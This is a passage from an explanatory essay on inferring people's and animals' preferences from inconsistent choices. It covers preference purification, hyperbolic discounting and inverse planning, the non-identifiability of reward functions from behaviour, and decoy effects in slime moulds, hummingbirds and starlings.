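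Much can depend on purification in harder cases, as a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker shows. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, knowing only the patient's past answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. Those answers violate expected utility, so the doctor fits prospect theory to them, treats its distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses as biases, and replaces them with the values that expected utility requires.

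Suppose the patient said that living with a weak arm would be exactly as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full recovery 1, her answer gives the weak arm a utility of 0.9. But suppose that, according to the fitted model, she treats a 90% chance as if it were 70%. The corrected utility of the weak arm is 0.7. An operation with an 80% chance of recovery has an expected utility of 0.8, so the doctor should operate. Yet her answer implies that she would refuse this operation, because she wanted at least a 90% chance of recovery.

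The doctor can reply that the patient's answers conflict, so some of them must be rejected. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown where the patient made an error. She had read that the chance was 90%, and would presumably have said so if asked. She chose as if she had a false belief about the probability, but that doesn't mean she had one. Infante and colleagues would allow a doctor to use the corrected numbers as a practical simplification, much as an economist might assign a single address to a worker who has two homes, but they would not accept that the patient had the corrected preference all along.

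### A rational agent in a psychological shell

Infante and colleagues think that purification relies on a strange picture of people, in which an inner agent reasons perfectly and has coherent preferences but is trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Purification is an attempt to recover that agent's preferences. Psychologists have found no such agent. As Kahneman had already argued, coherent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as incoherent ones, and we can't assume that coherence would remain if the psychology were taken away.

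They test the idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settled which was better for him overall, he would choose it, but they may not settle it. He would then have no preference between the two, though he would still feel Joe's pull towards whichever was in front. Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by giving in to that pull.

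If we required a rational agent to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking and stick to it. We would learn nothing about Joe from that ranking, because he hasn't invented one. The owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album had a similar gap in her preferences, and an observer would learn no more about her by guessing how to fill it.

Thoma restates this criticism as a dilemma. A purified preference might be one the person already has but doesn't show in her choices. In that case, everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against her own current judgement, as if from weakness of will, which is hard to believe. Or a purified preference might be only the one she would have in better circumstances, which may not reflect what she wants now. Someone who already had all publicly available information might have no desire to read, but that doesn't mean a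 curious, ignorant person doesn't really want to.

### Purification without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification requires one. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that eating a lot of sugar is bad for it, sometimes does so anyway, and immediately regrets it. We can say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, because that preference fits the rest of her attitudes. We don't have to suppose that a hidden part of her is already choosing fruit.

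Other defenders of purification make this idea more precise by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she arrived at them. For example, it forbids contradictory beliefs and requires someone who intends an end to intend what she believes to be the necessary means. A purified preference is one that the person would have if she were structurally rational but otherwise as similar as possible to her actual self. On this account, purifying someone's preferences is more like putting her existing attitudes in order than uncovering preferences hidden beneath them.

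But several equally small changes may each make a person consistent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to take the fruit, and nevertheless intends to take the cake. He could become consistent by dropping either the intention to take the cake or the intention to stay healthy. Choosing between these changes is like choosing which of Savage's answers to correct.

Defenders have suggested two ways to break the tie. The first is to look at how each repair would affect the rest of Joe's attitudes. If he also exercises, sees his doctor regularly and has given up smoking, he could not stop caring about his health without changing much more than one intention. This is good evidence about what he wants because it comes from his own conduct in other circumstances.

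The other is to use common knowledge about human welfare, such as that health is generally good for people. This can help someone who wants to do what is best for Joe, especially if, like Hausman, she treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person. It is much weaker evidence about Joe's goal. Joe can want something that is bad for him, so the fact that most people would be better off with fruit doesn't show whether he wants it.

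Another reply is that even if some of a person's true preferences may depend on context, choices can vary with context for different reasons. If Joe takes the cake because he hasn't noticed the fruit, pointing it out would correct a mistake. If he has noticed both and lets the display settle a close decision, there is no mistake to correct. His choices are the same in either case, so an observer needs other evidence, such as where he looked or what he says when asked about the fruit. This seems right, and it explains why neither side can settle the dispute for framing effects in general.

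### Wants that don't add up to a ranking

Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel by distinguishing a person's preferences between options from her desires about their features. As Slovic thought, a person may construct her preferences only when she has to choose, but she constructs them from her desires. Joe wants food that tastes good and food that is healthy, and both desires may be stable even if he has no stable ranking of cake and fruit.

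Suppose he would score the three foods like this:

| | Taste | Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | 8 | 2 |
| Fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Stale roll | 1 | 1 |

Joe gives taste a weight of w and health a weight of 1 − w. Cake is worth 8w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 6w, and fruit is worth 5 whatever w is, so cake is worth more if w is above a half. If Joe's desires fix w exactly, he has a definite ranking. But they may fix it only roughly, say between 0.4 and 0.6, and seeing the cake first may draw enough attention to its taste to push w up to 0.6. The roll is worth 1 whatever the weights are, so he never takes it.

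This accounts for all of Joe's choices and provides a rationale for Bernheim and Rangel's rule. When Joe always chooses one thing over another, his desires probably favour it under any weighting he would accept. When his choice depends on the display, his desires probably don't settle which option is better. The observer can conclude that Joe wants both taste and health without being able to say exactly how much of one Joe would give up for the other. He doesn't have to treat either of Joe's choices as an error or assume a hidden ranking.

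The scores are an interpretation, and others would fit the same few choices. Joe might care about taste alone and like cake and fruit almost equally. To find out, the observer would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by offering him two cakes that taste the same but differ in how healthy they are. If Joe takes the healthier cake wherever it stands, health matters to him. If he still takes whichever is in front, his earlier choices gave no reason to attribute the goal of health to him.

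### What the director has to decide

The cafeteria director has to put something at the front before this question is answered. Sunstein and Thaler argue that since any arrangement will influence customers, she may as well choose the one she thinks is best for them. Sugden would rather judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people than by an outsider's view of what people should prefer. Thoma raises a difficulty for her own approach, which allows the director to overrule Joe when he is wrong about how to get what he wants. If the director should respect his ends even when they are bad for him, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't also respect his choice of means.

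These arguments are about what the director may do, and she could accept any of them whatever Joe wants. The argument about SuperReasoner bears on his goals. If it is right, Joe may have no preference between cake and fruit, and watching more of his lunches wouldn't reveal one. Thoma's account explains why that wouldn't mean he wants nothing. He reaches past a stale roll at the front to get cake or fruit, so the display can't be all that guides him. If a customer took whatever was at the front, even the stale roll or an empty plate, the observer would have much less reason to think he had come for food.

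## Inferring what a person wants when they give in to temptation

Joe's choice of lunch depends on where the director puts the cake. Many people's choices also depend on how soon they can eat it. A woman may decide on Monday to have fruit on Friday, then take the cake when Friday comes. Such changes of mind regularly favour whatever is available at once, so an observer may be able to learn the pattern and allow for it when working out what she wants.

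Psychologists often describe the pattern with hyperbolic discounting, a formula for how much less a reward counts when someone has to wait for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate it with a simple version in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value:

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | She prefers |
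| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 110 ÷ 2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 | 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 | 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44 | $110 |

So she plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 arrives she takes the $100. Her preference changes nine days before that, when both sums are worth $10 to her. Few people are impatient enough to value $100 tomorrow at $50 today, but formulas that discount less steeply have the same effect. If the weight is 1/(1 + kd), she reverses this choice whenever k is above 0.1.

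On any single day, her preferences are transitive and a utility function fits them. But she violates consistency over time, which requires that her preference between two dated rewards not change just because days pass. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that only exponential discounting always meets this requirement. An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. If that proportion is 5%, waiting an extra day for $110 is worth $104.50 to the discounter, who therefore prefers it to $100, whether the $100 would come tomorrow or in a year.

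Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a reward of 30 one step after that. At the start, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 from going home, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer would think she wanted to exercise if they saw only that she joined, and the opposite if they saw only that she went home.

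### Two walks past a donut shop

Evans and colleagues imagine people walking through a small town to get lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but the route passes a donut shop, and she goes in and eats there. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch nearer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe.

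Evans and colleagues would call Alice naive, because she expects to feel the same way at the shop door as she does at the start. They would call Beth sophisticated, because she predicts that she would give in. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to both women, lunch at the cafe is worth 12, and each minute of walking counts as one unit of delay.

| Destination | Minutes from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
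| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 | |
| Second donut shop | 5 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | 6 |
| Cafe, direct route | 7 | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| Cafe, detour | 8 | 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 | |

Alice sets out for the cafe because it has the highest value to her at the start, 1.5. At the shop door, a donut is worth 6 to her and the cafe, two minutes further on, is worth 4. Beth knows that the direct route would end in a donut worth 1, so she takes the detour.

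An observer can also infer Alice's tastes from her walk. Suppose the cafe is worth c times as much to her as a donut. She passed up the nearer donut shop for the cafe, so c/8 must be more than 1/5, and c must be more than 1.6. She then stopped at the second shop, so c/3 must be less than 1, and c must be less than 3. So she values the cafe at between 1.6 and 3 donuts, even though she ate a donut.

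Her walk also reveals her bias. No exponential discounter would take it, because if the cafe is worth an extra three minutes' walk at the start, it must also be worth an extra two minutes at the shop door. With weights of 1/(1 + kd), the two conditions on c become

(1 + 7k)/(1 + 4k) < c < 1 + 2k,

and some value of c satisfies both only if k is more than 1/8. So if Alice's walk was deliberate and she knew the town, she discounts at least that steeply.

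The final choice of a donut would not, by itself, have revealed her taste for the cafe or her impatience. But a path isn't always so informative. If there were no detour, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because she knows that setting out for the cafe would only get her a donut later. Her walk would be perfectly efficient and look exactly like that of someone who prefers donuts, so an observer who assumed it reflected her preferences would be wrong about which lunch she values more.

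### Other explanations of the same walk

Alice might not have known about the nearer branch, or she might have chosen the second shop because its donuts are better. Evans and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their impatience, and the noise in their choices. Some walkers are naive, some are sophisticated, and some don't discount at all. The program calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed path, then multiplies this by how plausible that walker was beforehand. This method is called inverse planning because it runs a model of planning backwards, from actions to the wants and beliefs behind them.

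Evans and colleagues then compared the program's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker twice take an efficient route to the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, people without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, some thought Beth was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

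The program also favoured those explanations. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if her tastes lie in a narrow range, such as 1.6 to 3 donuts, while not knowing about the nearer branch explains it for many different tastes. Seeing her earlier trips to the cafe makes temptation much more plausible.

In the last experiment, the same person ate at a branch of the donut chain twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, even though she ate donuts more often. That probability rose when Evans and colleagues assumed from the start that very noisy choices were less likely. A program that left out temptation inferred that she prefers donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

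Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so an even split is still possible. (The usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points.) The result still suggests that people don't simply count meals, because if they did, almost everyone would have said she preferred donuts. But a probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, so three trips are weak evidence of what she wants.

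### Paying to limit one's own choices

Beth walks an extra minute so that she won't have the choice of buying a donut. Economists call this a commitment device. It is good evidence of both a want and a bias, because she would have no reason to avoid the shop if she preferred donuts or could resist them.

People do this outside simulated towns too. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that customers could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only benefit was the restriction itself. Of the 710 randomly selected customers offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Over a year, savings balances grew by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a comparison group.

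Ashraf and colleagues had earlier asked customers to choose between hypothetical smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, as we would expect if they wanted to protect their savings from themselves. But a locked account also protects money from relatives who ask for it, so opening one doesn't prove that a customer fears her own temptation. The 72% who refused may have been free of temptation, but they may also have needed their money within reach or, like Alice, not seen the problem coming.

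A commitment device shows what a person wants when she sets it up. She might well pay to undo it when she is at the bank in an expensive week. Skalse and Abate observe that when preferences change over time, no single plan is best, because the earlier and later preferences recommend different ones. Evans and colleagues treat the preference without any discounting as the person's real one. On this view, the woman who joins the gym and never goes wants to exercise, since 30 − 16 − 1 is well above 0. This is reasonable for a smoker who wishes she could quit, but the observer is choosing to count her preference for what comes sooner as a bias instead of as part of what she wants, and her behaviour doesn't determine that choice.

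### Any want can explain any behaviour

Observers face a milder problem even after they have made this decision. Suppose an observer knows exactly how a woman discounts and every cost of the gym, but not how much the benefits are worth to her. She joins only if they are worth more than 27, although without discounting, exercising would be worthwhile at anything above 17. If she never joins, the benefits could be worth 20 to her or only 10, so the observer can't tell whether exercising would be best for her. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if someone discounts in any way other than exponentially, her behaviour in a given environment generally isn't enough to work out which plan would serve her best.

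In the gym example, the observer could learn more by varying the effort that exercise takes. A woman who valued the benefits at 20 would join once the effort fell below about 11, while one who valued them at 10 would join only once it fell below about 5. But this works because he already knows how she discounts. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if he doesn't know how she turns wants into actions, he can't work out what she wants from any amount of behaviour in any circumstances.

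They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, foresight and biases. Her behaviour, or policy, π, lists what she would do in every possible situation. The observer knows all of π and looks for a planner and a reward function that produce it, so that p(R) = π.

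An observer can't identify a person's reward function R from her policy π alone, even though π specifies everything she would ever do. Suppose her planner p outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so every reward function is compatible with her behavior.

That planner is absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong list three absurd pairs that are worth looking at because they are so easy to construct:

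| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs her behaviour whatever she wants | 0 for every action | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

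The reward function in the middle row is an example of Shah's made-to-order utility function. Mindermann and Armstrong add that an observer who allows for biases has even more freedom, because he can adjust the planner as well as the reward function.

He can also reverse any sensible explanation. Suppose Alice really values the cafe at 12 and a donut at 6, and discounts hyperbolically. Now suppose instead that she values the cafe at −12 and a donut at −6, and that her planner changes the sign of every value and then does what the original planner did. The two sign changes cancel out, so this Alice takes the same route as the original Alice, here and in every other town, but she wants to avoid the cafe even more than the donuts. In symbols, the reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

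These explanations all predict the same behaviour from Alice, so in terms of the earlier table of evidence, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. But they imply different ways of helping her. A friend who believed the original explanation would help her get past the donut shop, one who believed the reversed explanation would keep her away from the cafe, and one who believed that she never makes mistakes would leave her alone. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory that invisible angels push everything around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the angels because they don't change any prediction, but someone who wants to help Alice can't ignore the difference between her possible wants.

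### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists usually deal with silly theories that fit the data by preferring simpler theories. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and reward function together explain Alice's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates that behaviour. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does", so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed pair adds only two changes of sign to the original explanation, so simplicity can hardly distinguish it from the truth.

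Mindermann and Armstrong think the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts what a particular person will pay for wine, and why the shift is different for chocolate. They present this as a conjecture, and it is harder to establish than the rest of their argument because nobody has a complete true explanation to measure. But the reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is wrong.

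The argument also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the true explanation in one letter. In a published review, a referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, expected the central claim to hold but complained that the draft put no limit on how long the "few extra lines" might be. The published version still relies on a judgement about which languages are reasonable. This leaves a gap in the proof, but it is hard to see how closing it would help an observer, because two changes of sign are short in any ordinary language. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

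### What an observer has to assume

People still routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because people can't get them from observing behaviour alone.

One such assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. It excludes the reversed Alice, who gets close to the worst result by her own standards almost every time. Defining a goal as what someone's choices tend to promote across changed circumstances also excludes her. If Alice eats at the cafe whenever no donut shop is on the way, her choices tend to promote lunch at the cafe, so avoiding the cafe can't be her goal under this definition. But the definition doesn't determine how much of her donut-eating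 comes from liking donuts and how much from impatience.

Another is that the observer already knows what people want in some situations. Economists who study choices over time face the same problem, since they can't tell from choices alone how much someone values each outcome, what she expects to happen and how she discounts the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions studies of tennis in which researchers assume that a server wants to win the game and use her serves to infer what she believes about her chances. If she plans the same way elsewhere, what they learn about her planning could help them infer wants they don't already know.

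Assumptions about where biases occur can help too. Researchers who train language models on people's ratings of answers usually assume that all the ratings are equally noisy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving ratings less weight where a cognitive bias is likely. Someone must first decide which ratings the bias has probably affected.

Asking Alice what she wants helps only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want, which is sensible but is one more assumption about the planner. If she says that she wishes she had gone to the cafe, most people would take that as good evidence. But speaking is also behaviour, so a complete list of what she would do already includes what she would say. The reversed planner makes her say the opposite of what she wants as reliably as it makes her walk the wrong way.

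Evidence about what happens inside a person is different, because two people can behave identically for different internal reasons. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her call is the same in either case, but the steps that lead to it are different:

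| What she wants | What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | When she calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To win money | The cards | When the chance is above one half |
| To lose to him | His behaviour | When the chance is below one half |

If we could read these steps in her head, we could tell what she wanted, provided we knew whether a pattern in her brain stood for her chance of winning or her chance of losing. If we got that backwards, we would get her goal backwards. Evidence about brains could therefore let an observer assume less about planning, as long as he can tell what the parts of the process represent. For example, he might find which pattern appears when she looks at winning cards and check whether it appears again when she decides to call.

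With a real poker player, we would more likely watch how she plays when she knows her opponent's hand. This would distinguish the two motives if we assume that she then plays to get what she wants. We can still use such evidence, but Mindermann and Armstrong's result shows that it works only together with this assumption, which we usually don't notice because nobody around us disputes it.

### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

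An observer with good assumptions can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from an unbiased one. For example, someone who didn't discount at all and walked to the cafe would show only that she valued it more than a donut, whereas Alice's walk showed that she valued it at between 1.6 and 3 donuts.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea by simulating people with various biases in small artificial worlds. They chose what each simulated person wanted, and a program that knew the person's bias tried to infer those wants from her behaviour. For every kind of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, some strength of the bias made her behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, given enough observations.

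They found the same thing with simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead all merged between two other cars, so their behaviour gave almost no evidence of which of four possible preferences they had. Short-sighted drivers also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who tried to overtake by going off the road. On a logarithmic average, the program gave the true preference a probability of about 50% for the most short-sighted drivers and 25%, no better than guessing, for the most far-sighted.

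The benefit disappears when the observer assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues also ran a program that treated everyone as rational apart from random noise. With systematically biased people, it could do worse than a program that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted person might take a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a bigger one further away. The program assumes she compared the two, so it infers the bigger one can't be worth much more to her.

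However, an observer doesn't have to get every detail of a bias right. In many of the simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random errors. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

Real people would provide a better test, but Chan and colleagues explain why it would be hard to run. To check an observer's conclusions, the experimenters would have to know what their subjects wanted, which they could only infer from the subjects' behaviour or statements, using assumptions of their own. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) avoids this difficulty by fixing the preferences of artificial agents and asking people to predict what the agents would choose. This can show how well people infer wants from choices, but only for agents that the researchers built.

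### Learning the bias from behaviour

Wrong assumptions about bias can do so much harm that it is appealing to have a computer learn the bias from data instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late after several long nights. She underestimated the work, but an assistant that attributed everything to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

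Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and some were also noisy. The researchers knew from Mindermann and Armstrong's result that the network would need some help. In one version, they gave it what the people wanted in 7,000 of 8,000 cases. In another, they gave it no information about wants but first trained it on perfectly rational choosers, so that it started from the assumption that people plan well. They measured success by how much reward the simulated person would get if someone acted on the wants the network had inferred.

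| What the network started with | Share of the possible reward, on average |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed assumption that people are perfectly rational | 67% |
| A fixed assumption that people are rational but noisy | 80% |
| Known wants in most cases | 90% |
| Training on rational choosers, then free to adjust | 86% |
| No assumption about how well people plan | 3% |

The network with no such assumption inferred almost nothing useful about wants, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of perfectly rational simulated people, compared with 64% for the network that had started from rational choosers. Its score for inferring wants was the same for every kind of simulated person, which suggests that it had learned to predict moves without using the wants. If so, it had found something close to the explanation that people want nothing. Accurate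 predictions of what someone will do are therefore not enough to show that an observer has understood her goals.

The neural network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues found that the approximation lost more than learning the bias gained. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network that was given most of the people's wants. The researchers concluded that, for now, it is better to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

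More recent work has made progress on parts of the problem, usually by assuming that the observer knows some of the answer. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate people in a maze who have to remember an object and then find the matching exit. A forgetful person may go back to look at the object again, which seems pointless if you assume she remembers it. From fewer than 100 steps, their program accurately estimated how quickly a person forgets, and could then choose whether to remind her of the object or tell her which way to turn. But they told the program from the start that she wanted the matching exit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows for people looking further ahead in some situations than in others. It infers a reward function, but doesn't claim that this is the person's true one.

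Inferring what people want is also difficult when they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an observer assumes only that someone's average regret becomes negligible as she learns, he can generally infer which action she prefers in each situation, but not how much she prefers it or how she ranks the others. To infer more, he has to assume something about how she makes mistakes while learning.

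An observer may also be able to expose a bias by intervening. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider people who choose repeatedly between options that sometimes succeed. Suppose a diner gets a good meal at a restaurant half the time but fails to notice one good meal in five. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 40% of the meals are good, so someone who sees only where they eat can never tell the two diners apart.

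Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, can be easier to detect. Suppose the observer secretly arranges a long run of bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner will eventually stop going, but one who is convinced the restaurant is good may explain the bad meals away and keep going. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under their model of confirmation bias, a long enough run lets the observer tell these diners apart with as little error as he likes, provided the biased diner is confident enough to begin with. The test doesn't work on the diner who overlooks one good meal in five, because she notices every bad meal and gives up on the restaurant just as an unbiased diner would.

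## Animals whose choices break the rules

Researchers who study biased choices in people can seldom check what those people really want. Biologists who study animal feeding have a partial check, because they can measure which foods help an animal grow, survive and breed. They can therefore say what its feeding is for even if its choices are inconsistent.

### A third meal for a slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can spread over 900 square centimetres. It has no brain or nerves. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether it makes the same kinds of inconsistent choices as people and other animals.

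Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment in which Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds two foods, one with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal under bright light, which damages the cell. The moulds went to each about equally often. When the researchers added a third food, with 1% oatmeal in the dark, few moulds chose it, but about 80% went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* adds that the moulds were starved, but says they preferred one of the first two foods from the start. In both accounts, adding a worse food made one of the original foods more popular.

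This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option should never make an existing option more popular. The stricter constant-ratio rule also requires the existing options to keep their popularity relative to each other. Suppose 60 of 100 animals choose A and 40 choose B, and 10 choose C when it is added. Under the constant-ratio rule, 54 should still choose A and 36 should choose B. If 59 choose A and 31 choose B, the animals have broken that rule but not regularity. If 65 choose A and 25 choose B, they have broken both. Both rules are versions of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different requirement from the independence axiom that the Allais choices violate. Researchers call the inferior third option a decoy.

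The slime mould's choices between pairs of foods were transitive, so it passed one test of coherence and failed another.

The mould's anatomy suggests how it could do both. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes how the parts of the cell near food pulse faster and soften, which draws fluid towards them, while the parts in bright light stiffen. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) explains that a tube carrying more fluid grows thicker at the expense of the others. A tube that carries more fluid early on therefore tends to keep thickening, and once the mould has a thick tube to one food, it is unlikely to build one to a better food.

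Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled this process in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. In their model, a cell with weak feedback spreads itself almost evenly across the foods, while one with very strong feedback commits to whichever food gets ahead first. The feedback strength that best picks out the better food rises with the number of foods, so a cell that chooses well among four may choose badly between two. Adding a food can therefore change the cell's preferences without changing how attractive the other foods are.

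The model doesn't fully explain the 80%. It describes foods only as better or worse, so two equally good foods would stay equally popular on average whatever other food the researchers added. Feedback alone could produce the result only if the dark food was slightly better from the start and strong feedback hid the difference when there were only two foods. Adding a worse, lit food as a decoy would help test this. The decoy should make the 5% food more popular if the mould compares similar foods, but the dark food should still gain if feedback is responsible.

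### Birds that were hungrier

Biologists had already found similar effects in animals with brains. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that both species changed their relative preference between two options when a third became available. They argued against the view that natural selection should have made animals' decisions immune to such effects.

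Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, gave hummingbirds a choice of artificial flowers:

| Flower | Nectar (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gained (joules per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and sweet | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Large and weak | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy has less nectar than the small, sweet flower, and its nectar is less sweet. People usually choose an option more often when a decoy like this, worse in every respect, is added. Seven birds broke regularity, but six of them did so by choosing the large, weak flower more often when the decoy was present.

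Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that the experiments had changed how hungry the animals were. Unlike people, animals can't be told what their options are. They have to learn by feeding, and some sets of options are more filling than others. An animal whose preferences change as a result isn't contradicting itself, any more than a person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and coffee to lamb after it.

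The hummingbirds' results fit this explanation. A bird that divided its visits equally between the first two flowers would gain about 87 joules per second, while one that made a fifth of its visits to the decoy would gain about 81.5. Over 150 or more choices, the second bird would fall behind, giving it a reason to favour the flower that supplied energy fastest. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment with gray jays, in which one group had collected about 62 raisins before the crucial test and the other only about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to reach deep into a tube, where a jay may be at greater risk, for three raisins instead of one.

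They then ran their own test with starlings. The birds chose between a large reward after a long delay and a small reward after a short one. Both gave the same amount of food per second of waiting, as 5 units after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds would. One decoy was a slower version of the large reward, and the other was a smaller version of the small one. A minute passed between feeding opportunities, so birds that sometimes took the first decoy ate more overall than birds that sometimes took the second.

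| Test | Effect on preference for the large reward |
| --- | --- |
| No decoys, but extra food to imitate their effect on intake | Stronger when intake was low (p < 0.01) |
| Decoys, with intake left to differ | Apparently stronger when intake was low (p = 0.06) |
| Decoys, with extra food to equalise intake | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

In the group whose intake differed, the birds appeared to break regularity and the constant-ratio rule, but only when Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared a two-option test from one feeding regime with a three-option test from the other. When intake was the same in both tests, they found no violations. With only six birds in each of the two decoy groups, they could easily have missed a small decoy effect. But the first test shows that a difference in food intake can shift preferences without any decoy.

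Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that this explains every inconsistent choice by an animal. It seems less likely to explain the slime mould's inconsistent choices, because the mould needs no long training on the foods and can touch all of them before choosing.

### Circular choices that improve survival

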